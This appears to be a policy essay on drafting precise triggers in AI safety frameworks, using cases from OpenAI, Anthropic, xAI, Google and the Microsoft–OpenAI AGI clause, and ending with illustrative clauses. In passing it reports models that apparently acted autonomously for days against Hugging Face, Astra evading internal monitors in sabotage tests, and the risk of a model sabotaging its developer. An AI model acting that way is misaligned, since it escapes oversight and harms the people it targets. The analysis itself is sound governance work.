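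The Hugging Face incident weakened OpenAI's defence for later models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models involved had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. If he is right about the autonomy, A and B were both present, and the February disagreement no longer matters for those models.

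Johnston and others also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and develop previously unknown exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Johnston acknowledged that the exploits used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough to meet the first condition. A critic relying on the second would have to show that the target was well defended and the strategy new, which may be easier than cataloguing exploits at every level of severity.

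OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It said in August that its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level.

### Astra

OpenAI had to apply the Critical condition to its next model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

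The framework's table appears to require more than a partial pause. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Another passage requires safeguards "during development" for such models, which makes sense only if some development continues. The two passages are consistent if the company stops, specifies the controls, and then resumes development under them.

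But the halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" the controls, even if it hasn't built them, so a company could write a standard and resume work the same day. The later duty to have safeguards during development limits this somewhat, but those safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework sets no numerical threshold for that.

It is also unclear whether the halt applied on 7 August, because "cannot rule out" is not the same as "reaches". OpenAI could argue that the duty began on 1 September, when it formally concluded that Astra was Critical. Before such a finding, the framework says the company starts work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it calls for extra safeguards during development if a model is "forecasted to reach" Critical. These passages support what OpenAI did in August better than they support a complete halt. But OpenAI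 had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February because it couldn't rule High out, and a critic could fairly ask it to do the same for Critical, which is a more dangerous level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. When it was published, the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and many other Astra workloads remained paused until they met the new requirements. Some Astra training and testing already met them and continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and allowed the company to strengthen its training systems, so the pause can't be attributed entirely to the Critical condition. The large run restarted on 28 August.

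Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown as required by the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was more critical, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but that "neither is stopping". Both descriptions are accurate. Whether OpenAI's continued work breached the framework depends on whether "halt further development" covers all work on the model or only work outside the new controls, and on when OpenAI had specified those controls. Its August posts list kinds of control, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but don't give a date on which a complete Critical standard existed.

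OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, saying that its safeguards were sufficient. That day, its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI considered the model better aligned than its predecessor and had other protections, so the release may well have been reasonable. But the phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how often a monitor may fail before a model no longer meets the condition for release.

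A drafter could make the duty to stop more exact:

> From the day the developer cannot rule out Critical capability, it must stop training and using the model. It may continue to test the model's capabilities and safeguards, and to do any work for which the published Critical controls are already in operation.

The exception for tests matters because a complete halt would prevent the developer from finding out whether the model is Critical. "In operation" replaces "specified", and "published" lets outsiders compare the controls with what the company later says it did. However, a developer without ready-made controls would lose weeks of training on a model that might turn out to be harmless, so developers have a good reason to build the controls early.

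### A threshold that nobody applies

Some conditions depend on a developer's decision. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. Each tier has its own mitigations. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra, and accused OpenAI of three breaches of SB 53.

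OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. That answer might be adequate for cybersecurity, where the two frameworks overlap. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. OpenAI could also have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them.

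If a developer never assigns a tier, nobody can tell which mitigations it must apply. The drafter should therefore require the developer to assign one by a deadline, with wording such as "before any internal use, the developer must assign and record a tier in each category". The text should also name a default tier, preferably the highest, that applies if the developer misses the deadline.

### Numbers and their baselines

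A numerical threshold is less vague, but a developer can still dispute which models it covers. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a threshold that Elon Musk's company xAI adopted in August 2025. Under it, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

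On a test with 1,000 independent questions, chance alone can easily move a score near 50% by three percentage points in either direction. A developer could also run the test several times and report the best score. The drafter should fix the number of questions and runs in advance and require the score to be below the threshold by more than the margin of error.

A term such as "material increase" needs a baseline as well as a number. Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and then that it had run additional ones. The increase over Gemini 3 Pro was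 plainly material, but Google could have argued for comparing the update with the previous version of Deep Think, which would have made the increase smaller. The framework should define the baseline as the last fully evaluated configuration, including how long the model may reason in it.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had a similar fault, because it could refer to the rate of progress or to researchers' productivity. If half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from buying more computing power, AI that doubles what researchers achieve makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, assuming the growth in computing power stays the same.

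Anthropic's April 2026 rewording uses the overall rate of progress, which is closer to the danger the company was worried about. This rate is harder to measure, because researchers disagree about how to combine many different abilities into one rate. It could also double because investors doubled their spending, with no help from AI. A drafter who wants to measure AI's contribution has to write "because of the model's work" and say how the developer will estimate that contribution.

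OpenAI also uses past progress as a baseline. One of its tests for Critical self-improvement is a generational improvement, "e.g., from OpenAI o1 to OpenAI o3", in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the original progress took about 20 weeks. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and announced o3 14 weeks later, on 20 December, which would make the threshold less than three weeks. The full release of o1 on 5 December came 19 weeks before the release of o3 on 16 April 2025, which would make it nearly four. The drafter could avoid the problem by writing "in 28 days or less". The pace must also be sustainable for "several months", which needs a number too.

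A fixed baseline is useful because it doesn't move when competitors improve. OpenAI's test for High biological capability compares the model's help against that of tools available in 2021. But finding test subjects who work as people did in 2021 gets harder each year, so the text should let the developer use recorded results from that period.

### Counting days

Anthropic's three-day overrun in 2024 shows how little it takes to miss an interval that the text doesn't define clearly.

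Suppose a developer promises tests every three months. It starts a round on 1 March, finishes on 20 March and approves the report on 2 April. The three months could end on 1 June, 20 June or 2 July, depending on whether they run from the start of the round, its finish or the report's approval. If the next round finishes on 23 June, the developer is 22 days late, three days late or nine days early. It might also argue that it only had to start the next round within three months.

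Anthropic's decision to lengthen the interval to six months made lateness less likely, but a longer interval also gives a model more time to gain dangerous skills between tests. It was the clarified definition that dealt with the ambiguity. A drafter can write:

> The developer must finish each round of tests within 90 days of finishing the previous round. Day 1 is the day after the previous round finished, and weekends and holidays count.

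Intervals are safer to state in days than in months, because months vary in length. Under California's Civil Code, time limits set by law exclude the first day and include the last, unless the last is a holiday. A private framework should state its own rule for counting days, because a company's staff in Dublin and San Francisco may otherwise count differently. A short grace period for a fault in the test equipment would do little harm if the developer has to record the reason. The clause should also require an earlier test if training produces a large jump in ability, since the jump could come well before the next scheduled test.

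### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years, where "compute" means computing power, usually in the form of specialised chips. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute.

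The promise contains a number and a period but leaves the quantity unclear. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips in the first of the four years, when it makes the promise, and 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 in the next three. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading of "20%" | Chip-years owed over four years |
| --- | --- |
| A fifth of one year's work by the original chips, spread over four years | 200 |
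| A fifth of the original chips for all four years | 800 |
| A fifth of whatever chips the company has each year | 3,000 |

The largest figure is 15 times the smallest. The words "to date" rule out the last reading, though many people who heard "20% of compute" probably assumed it. Those words also mean that the promised compute becomes a smaller share of the company's total as the company grows. On the middle reading, the company could meet its whole four-year commitment of 800 chip-years in the fourth year with only a tenth of its chips.

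"Secured" might include chips that the company had ordered but not received. OpenAI could also argue that it was free to provide most of the compute near the end of the period, in July 2027, and that other teams' work on the same problem counts. If so, nobody could have proved a breach in May 2024, even if Fortune's report was accurate. This argument fits poorly with what the company led people to expect, but the promise set no yearly minimum.

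A better version would state a number of chip-hours for each quarter, list the kinds of research that count, and require the company to publish what it provided. It should also specify whether offering computing power is enough or the researchers must be able to use it. A quarterly minimum would have shown within months whether the team was getting its share. The text could let the team carry unused hours forward, because research needs vary and staff shouldn't have to run pointless experiments to use up a quota.

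### When the test can't decide

OpenAI's treatment of A and B in February shows how much the default for uncertain results matters. For hacking, OpenAI had three benchmarks with thresholds set in advance. When a model passed all three, OpenAI applied the protections against misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model was High, even though passing did not prove it. For autonomy, OpenAI had proxies but no such rule, so it could treat an uncertain result as a negative one.

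A proxy is often the best available test for a capability, so drafters shouldn't forbid its use. The text should name the proxy, set the score at which the developer can no longer rule out the capability, and list what the proxy fails to measure. The developer should choose the score before it sees the results. If the model reaches the test's maximum score, the developer needs a harder test.

Under the cautious default, the threshold may end up covering every new model, because as models improve, more of them will reach the point where nobody can rule out a dangerous capability. Strict consequences also put pressure on the people who judge whether a model meets the threshold. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think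 this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but it might lead another company to do so.

Temporary safeguards reduce that pressure, because the developer doesn't have to choose immediately between doing nothing and stopping everything:

> If the developer's tests cannot rule out a listed capability, the developer must apply the interim safeguards at once. After 30 days it must apply the full safeguards, unless a new test has ruled the capability out.

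The interim safeguards would have to be specific, such as live monitoring and no unsupervised access to the internet. Under this clause, OpenAI would have needed interim protection against misalignment as soon as it could not rule out autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, whichever side was right about the meaning of "in conjunction with". For Astra, the 30 days would have run from 7 August to 6 September. OpenAI reached its decision on 1 September, before the deadline, but it would have needed the full safeguards in place by 6 September even if its testers had still been undecided.

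## Deciding who interprets the text and how it may change

Even a well-drafted trigger leaves questions that someone must answer before a launch, such as whether a partner programme is really a test. If the text doesn't say who decides, the team that wants to launch usually will. A draft should therefore name an interpreter and set a deadline for the decision. It should also limit changes to the wording, because a company could otherwise avoid an unfavourable interpretation by rewriting the trigger the day before a launch.

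### Who could decide

| Interpreter | Speed | Independence | Access to facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company officer or safety group | Hours or days | Low | Almost complete |
| Board or trust | Days or weeks | Moderate, depending on who appoints the members | Mostly what management sends |
| Outside reviewer | Weeks | Fairly high, if the company can't choose the reviewer alone | What the contract allows |
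| Regulator with rule-making power | Months | High | Reports, and whatever the law lets it demand |
| Court | Often years | Highest | Broad, but usually after the event |

An officer inside the company can answer a question about the text the same day. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) provided that where the text was "unintentionally ambiguous", the company would follow the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or its chief executive, then aim to clarify the wording in the next update. The policy didn't specify whose judgement prevailed if the two disagreed, or who decided whether an ambiguity was unintentional. Under version 3.4, the officer still makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", but the policy no longer includes the footnote about clarifying the text afterwards.

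The officer has a conflict of interest because they work for the company that is waiting to launch. A board has more authority over the launch but still answers for the company's finances. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on policy changes. Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, the assessments it publishes every three to six months. The Trust must also approve the reviewers.

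This gives the Trust some control over who checks the company's reasoning, but no power to interpret the policy. The review covers the quality of a report and its redactions. It may come too late to affect a launch, because the reviewer receives the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and then has 30 days to comment. If the Trust doesn't ask for a review, one is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each find that the redactions are significant, which usefully prevents one reluctant decision-maker from blocking that finding. But the company decides whether the model is highly capable. GovAI warned in its assessment of version 3.0 that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework", and the April changes only partly address that concern.

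Anthropic's conditions for reviewers are worth copying. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. A drafter could keep such a reviewer on call to answer questions of interpretation within five working days. The developer would have to pay for this and share confidential plans, and few organisations have the expertise.

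A regulator can settle what a term means for every company at once. New York's new AI office could do this for "operate", but it would need months, which is too long for a developer about to open access. Regulators may also lack the facts before a launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that the US government's pre-release review is voluntary and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which would give officials the facts earlier.

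New York's office could also adopt the "no-action letter" used by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In these letters, staff answer some companies' questions by stating that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described. A similar letter about a partner programme could take weeks instead of months. Its reliability would depend on how accurately the company described the programme.

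A court is the most independent interpreter and can compel evidence, but it normally rules after the launch. Ten months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began, no court had ruled on it. A framework can't keep a dispute out of court by making the officer's reading "final", because California's Attorney General could still ask a judge to read the text differently.

The officer's reading might still carry some weight if the officer wrote it down early. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges should defer to a federal agency's reading of its own unclear regulation only if, among other conditions, the reading reflects the agency's considered judgement rather than a position adopted for convenience in a lawsuit. A company can't claim that deference, but a judge might well apply the same reasoning to the officer's note.

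For most developers, the officer should decide first, and the board, trust or outside reviewer should be able to overrule the decision before launch. If they haven't resolved a disagreement by then, the stricter reading should apply. This rule causes some unnecessary delay, but it favours safety and gives the officer a reason to ask early.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI "AGI" clause

For almost seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract that depended on when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover the AGI.

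The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI's charter used almost the same words. But OpenAI's announcement of the partnership described a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level", and more fields than any one person. A system that knew more law and medicine than anyone alive might fit the announcement's description and still fail the contract's test, because much valuable work is physical.

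According to OpenAI's website, the board of its non-profit would make the decision. The board had no shares to protect, but it was part of OpenAI, which would gain from ending Microsoft's rights. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in a licence that the board could, on paper, end by deciding that a vague phrase now applied.

The companies later used a dollar figure to define AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a December 2024 report by The Information about an agreement from 2023. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was more precise than "most economically valuable work", but it was based on profit, so it might have included a very profitable advertising tool and excluded a brilliant scientific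 system that OpenAI gave away. The word "ability" also left room for dispute, since OpenAI could have used a forecast to claim it had reached AGI before it had earned the money.

By mid-2025, press reports described the clause as an obstacle in the talks over OpenAI's restructuring, with Microsoft pressing to remove it. The October 2025 agreement kept the clause but required an "independent expert panel" to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). It also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would still continue until the panel verified AGI.

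The panel suited that contract because OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft needed protection from a premature declaration. A safety trigger usually creates the opposite incentive, because a developer takes on duties when it declares a model "deployed" or "Critical". The greater danger is then that the developer never makes the declaration, which would leave a panel that can only verify declarations with nothing to verify. A safety framework should let someone else, such as a trustee or a set number of staff, refer the question to the panel.

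The Decoder criticised how much money depended on definitions that the companies could change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and the company's chief scientist planned to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to "define what that means" when the time came. A research programme can reasonably leave a term undefined until then, but nobody could enforce a duty that depended on that term.

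OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on OpenAI's website in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, the companies amended their agreement again. OpenAI (2026) said the changes would bring "flexibility, certainty" and greater predictability. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, subject to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that last phrase to mean the end of the AGI clause.

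OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that reading in September, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Spyglass quotes. Under the October 2025 terms, the companies' lawyers could have spent months arguing over whether a president's remark to reporters was a declaration by OpenAI. A clause that depends on a declaration should specify who signs it and where the company publishes it.

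The companies solved their problem by replacing a contested event with calendar dates. A safety duty can't rely on dates alone, because a dangerous model may arrive before the date, but a date is a good backstop. Suppose the developer in the invented release history must finish its assessment before deployment or within 45 days of staff first using the model for work, whichever comes first. Staff start using it on day 10. Even if the developer successfully argues that "deployment" means general availability on day 90, the assessment is due by day 55.

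### Anthropic's change to its security standard

Naming a good interpreter achieves little if the company can change the text when convenient. In May 2025, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard in Anthropic's policy required strong protection against most attackers who might try to steal a model's weights. The only insiders it had expressly excluded from this requirement were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

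The new wording could exclude many people from the attackers the policy covered. A footnote defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or "can request time-limited access" to them. The policy's glossary didn't define those systems. Read literally, "can request" covers any employee who may submit a request, even if the security team would refuse it. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers covered, so anyone who skipped the footnote would have been misled.

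Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it, and that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees the exclusion covered. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For biological and similar weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards generally, than from theft, and added that relatively few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

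The argument about automated research holds if one accepts its premises. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a single employee who steals the weights and posts them online could give thousands of people a model without safeguards. But Anthropic could reasonably think that, at that level of risk, the drawbacks of stopping its most trusted engineers outweighed the benefits. It also published the change before the release, as its policy required.

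The amendment's timing did more damage than the reasons for it. Readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic could have met the old standard on 22 May, and the policy didn't require the company to tell them. Saying that it could have, if that was true, would have answered most of the criticism; otherwise, readers needed to know that the amendment had made the release possible. A rule on amendments should therefore require the developer to state whether any planned launch would have violated the old text.

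A log also has to record what a company removes. That same month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped an early promise concerning ASL-4, the next level up. The changelog for version 2.1 did record the decision to drop a commitment to define each level's tests before building models at the level below. But the summary on Anthropic's website mentioned only the new, general commitment that replaced it. Obsolete later added that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from that page, discussed the changes.

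A larger amendment followed in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped language implying that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. A critic could say that Anthropic raised the threshold just as it was about to cross it. In Anthropic's favour, it had been preparing the rewrite for much longer than two weeks, and it published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks although it had concluded that the threshold didn't require one.

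Commentators gave Anthropic some credit for making this change openly. Writers at GovAI disliked the change at first, but came to think that admitting real constraints was better than leaving in place commitments the company wouldn't follow. They noted that many people had believed the pause commitment was binding, even though a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regretted the loss of hard commitments but thought an official break with them "higher integrity than silently breaking them later", and better still than changing the policy silently just before a release.

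### What SB 53's 30 days allow

SB 53 was not in force in May 2025, but its rule on amendments would apply to a similar change to a statutory framework today. A large developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

Suppose the developer in the invented history has a framework that requires protection against theft by any employee before deployment. On day 38, the company changes the requirement to exclude theft by engineers with access to the weights. It gives the twelve partners access on day 40 and publishes the new text on day 68. On a simple reading, it has met the publication deadline, although the partners have used the model for 28 days under a standard the public hasn't seen. The rule doesn't require advance notice, outside approval or a persuasive justification.

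The Attorney General would have two good replies. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework and comply with it, so arguably an unpublished amendment isn't yet part of the framework and the old text still governed on day 40. Leaving the old version on the website for a month after abandoning it might also break the law's rule against misleading statements. The company could answer that the 30 days allowed for publishing a change would then be pointless. A developer can avoid this argument by publishing the change before relying on it.

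Anthropic's rule on when it must publish changes has become slightly weaker. In version 2.2, it promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect", while in version 3.4 it promises to publish "prior to or on" the effective date. Under the newer wording, a company could publish a weaker standard and launch under it later the same day.

The word "material" is also open to dispute. A developer that calls a change minor or a "clarification" may decide that it owes no justification. OpenAI's note in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a developer can do this in a launch document. Whatever the developer calls it, a change should count as material if there is any realistic case in which the developer would have to do less after it.

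Some good-faith clarifications would fail that test. In version 3.4, Anthropic considered a case in which AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down and overall progress stays constant. According to the changelog, the company would not consider its threshold crossed. A reader of the earlier text might have expected the opposite, so the answer may narrow the trigger. But Anthropic published the question, its answer and its reasons, and an interpretive note should include all three.

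### A procedure for decisions and amendments

The developer should record its decision before the launch, while it can still change its plans. An entry for the partner programme in the invented history might read:

> On day 36, the safety officer decided that opening access to twelve partners on day 40 is a deployment under section 4 of framework version 2, because the partners will use the model in their own business. The evidence was the signed contracts and expected usage. The partnerships team raised the only objection, which is attached. A change in any partner's use will trigger a review.

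Each log entry should have a date that nobody can alter and should identify the exact version of the model. Company lawyers may dislike keeping a log that a prosecutor could obtain, but a prosecutor could also obtain the emails and chat messages in which staff discussed the same question less carefully. Most entries can stay private. When a decision settles a question that will come up again, the developer should publish a short note giving the answer and the reason without naming the partners.

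Two rules would prevent most last-minute changes:

> A clarification applies only to launches that take place after the developer publishes it.

> A change that could reduce the developer's duties takes effect 30 days after publication. It does not apply to any model that staff were already using for the company's work on the day of publication.

Under the second rule, Anthropic's amendment of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 June, so Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old standard on 22 May. If Anthropic was right about the insiders, that could have delayed a useful model for little benefit. The text could let a trust or outside reviewer waive the waiting period if it publishes its reasons before the launch. Changes that only add protection should take effect immediately.

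Staff also need a way to object, because they may be the only people who know that a "test" partner is using the model in full production. Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports and offers more than one recipient, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. In March 2026, the company also published a way to ask informal questions about possible violations, which helps an engineer who is unsure what the policy means and doesn't want to accuse anyone.

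Those channels provide for a prompt investigation but don't require an answer before launch. A drafter could require someone other than the original decision-maker to reply in writing, before access opens, to any objection about a trigger. To stop one person from blocking a release indefinitely, the reply could be due within three working days, and the launch could go ahead once the objector has it. For objections raised after access opens, the same deadline should apply, and the person replying should have the power to suspend access.

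## A worked clause tested on a model's release history

After deciding who will interpret a trigger, a drafter has to decide how much to leave to that person's judgement. A trigger such as "used by 100 staff" sets a fixed threshold, while "used extensively" is a general standard that requires more judgement.

### Fixed lines and general standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a judge or official settles that of a standard afterwards. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to research where the line should go. A standard costs more to use, because everyone it covers has to predict what it requires and a court then has to decide whether they were right.

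Suppose researching a fixed line costs $500,000 and writing a standard costs $100,000, and that legal advice on each launch costs $5,000 under the line and $50,000 under the standard. The line becomes cheaper overall at the ninth launch. Ten developers covered by a statute, with six launches a year each, would reach nine launches in about two months, but a single company with two launches a year would need more than four years. The case for a fixed line is therefore usually stronger in a statute than in one company's framework.

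Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. An employee deciding whether to give a hundredth colleague access can quickly check a numerical limit. He treats the amount of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard, so a rule can have six conditions and a standard can be two words long.

The main argument for flexibility is that definitions go out of date. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a 1992 American law that put royalties on digital music recorders and was obsolete within six years. Its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive, so a court held that the law didn't cover the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from hard drives.

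A fixed threshold also encourages companies to design products that fall just below it. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly based on how fast the chips exchanged data. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia soon offered two new chips for the Chinese market with transfer rates below the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Officials believed that such chips could be almost as useful as the restricted ones for training AI models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials replaced the transfer-rate test a year later with measures of performance and a test of whether the chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres.

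The argument for a numerical threshold is that outsiders can check it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* compares a speed limit of 55 with an instruction to "drive safely". The limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but the driver and the police officer both know what it is. Checking matters even more for internal AI use, where the developer has nearly all the information. A critic who learns from a court filing that 1,500 staff had access can show that a company passed a threshold of 100, but would struggle to show that the use was "extensive".

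General wording can also cover too much. According to the same article, a literal reading of the American ban on using a computer "without authorization" could make it a crime to share a password with a spouse. Before courts narrowed the law, prosecutors charged people who had only broken a website's terms of service.

A drafter can combine a fixed line with a standard that applies only to attempts to get round it. American tax law, for example, has thousands of detailed rules, and since 2010 a statute has also denied tax benefits to certain transactions that lack a real economic effect or a substantial purpose apart from saving tax. An anti-avoidance standard brings back some uncertainty, so it should apply only where delay or avoidance was a main purpose. A company that gives 90 people access because it has only 90 engineers can then rely on the fixed line.

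### A clause for a company framework

The clause below is an illustration, not the text of any company's framework. A company should choose numbers that suit its size.

| Part | Wording | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | "The company must know a model's risks before people rely on it or it can do serious damage." | Guides anyone who has to interpret the other parts |
| Model | "A covered model is any general-purpose AI model the company trains, under any name, unless recorded tests show that it is no riskier than a model the company has already fully assessed." | Spares weak models, but only after the company has tested them |
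| External deployment | "Letting anyone outside the company use or copy the model, directly or through another product. Contractors and cloud hosts that act only for the company are inside it." | Covers hosted access and downloads, but not storage on rented servers |
| Internal use | "Using the model's output in the company's work. This is extensive once 100 staff have access, or once the model can change live software, a training run or its own monitoring without a person approving each change." | The number is easy to check, and the second condition covers a powerful agent with few users |
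| Testing | "Using the model to learn about it, under a written plan that sets an end date, a maximum number of users and what may happen to the output. Testing is neither internal use nor external deployment." | Exempts real trials without an argument about motives |
| Substantial modification | "Any change after which a finding of the last full assessment may no longer hold." | Stops small changes from adding up unnoticed |
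| Timing | "The company must finish a full assessment before extensive internal use or external deployment begins, and before it puts a substantially modified model to either use. It must publish a summary by the first day of external deployment." | The assessment can still change the decision, and outsiders can read the summary when they get access |
| Decider | "The safety officer decides in writing, before access opens, whether this section applies. An outside reviewer may overrule the officer. If they disagree, or if nobody has decided, the stricter reading applies." | Gives a quick answer and makes silence costly |
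| Avoidance | "Labels do not matter. If a main purpose of an arrangement is to delay an assessment, the assessment is due when it would have been due without the arrangement." | Backs up the fixed lines |

The exemption for testing applies only to the duty to assess. Accidents during tests need their own clause, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

The clause also covers public models that staff use in a riskier form. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) includes these in its definition of internal use if the internal version has greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Under the clause, a weaker filter is a substantial modification whenever the last assessment relied on the stronger one.

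### A clause for a statute

A company can correct a bad number in its framework next month, but a legislature may take years, so a statute needs a built-in way to be updated. It also needs more presumptions, because it applies to companies that would rather not be covered. This version is also an illustration.

| Part | Wording | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | "This chapter concerns the most advanced AI models, and others that substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe." | Limits how far a regulator can later extend the law |
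| Model | "A covered model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting all later training, or a model derived from one." | A developer can usually tell before training whether the law will apply |
| External deployment | "Making the model available for use or copying to any person or public body outside the developer, directly or through another product. A contractor or host that acts only for the developer is not outside it." | Includes government customers |
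| Internal use | "Using the model's output in the developer's work. This is extensive once 100 staff have access, or once the model can change live software, a training run or its own monitoring without a person approving each change." | Gives a meaning to the word SB 53 leaves undefined |
| Testing | "Use to learn about the model, under a written plan that sets an end date, a maximum number of users and what may happen to the output. It is neither internal use nor external deployment if the developer proves that the plan existed before access opened and that the users followed it." | The developer has the evidence, so it should have to produce it |
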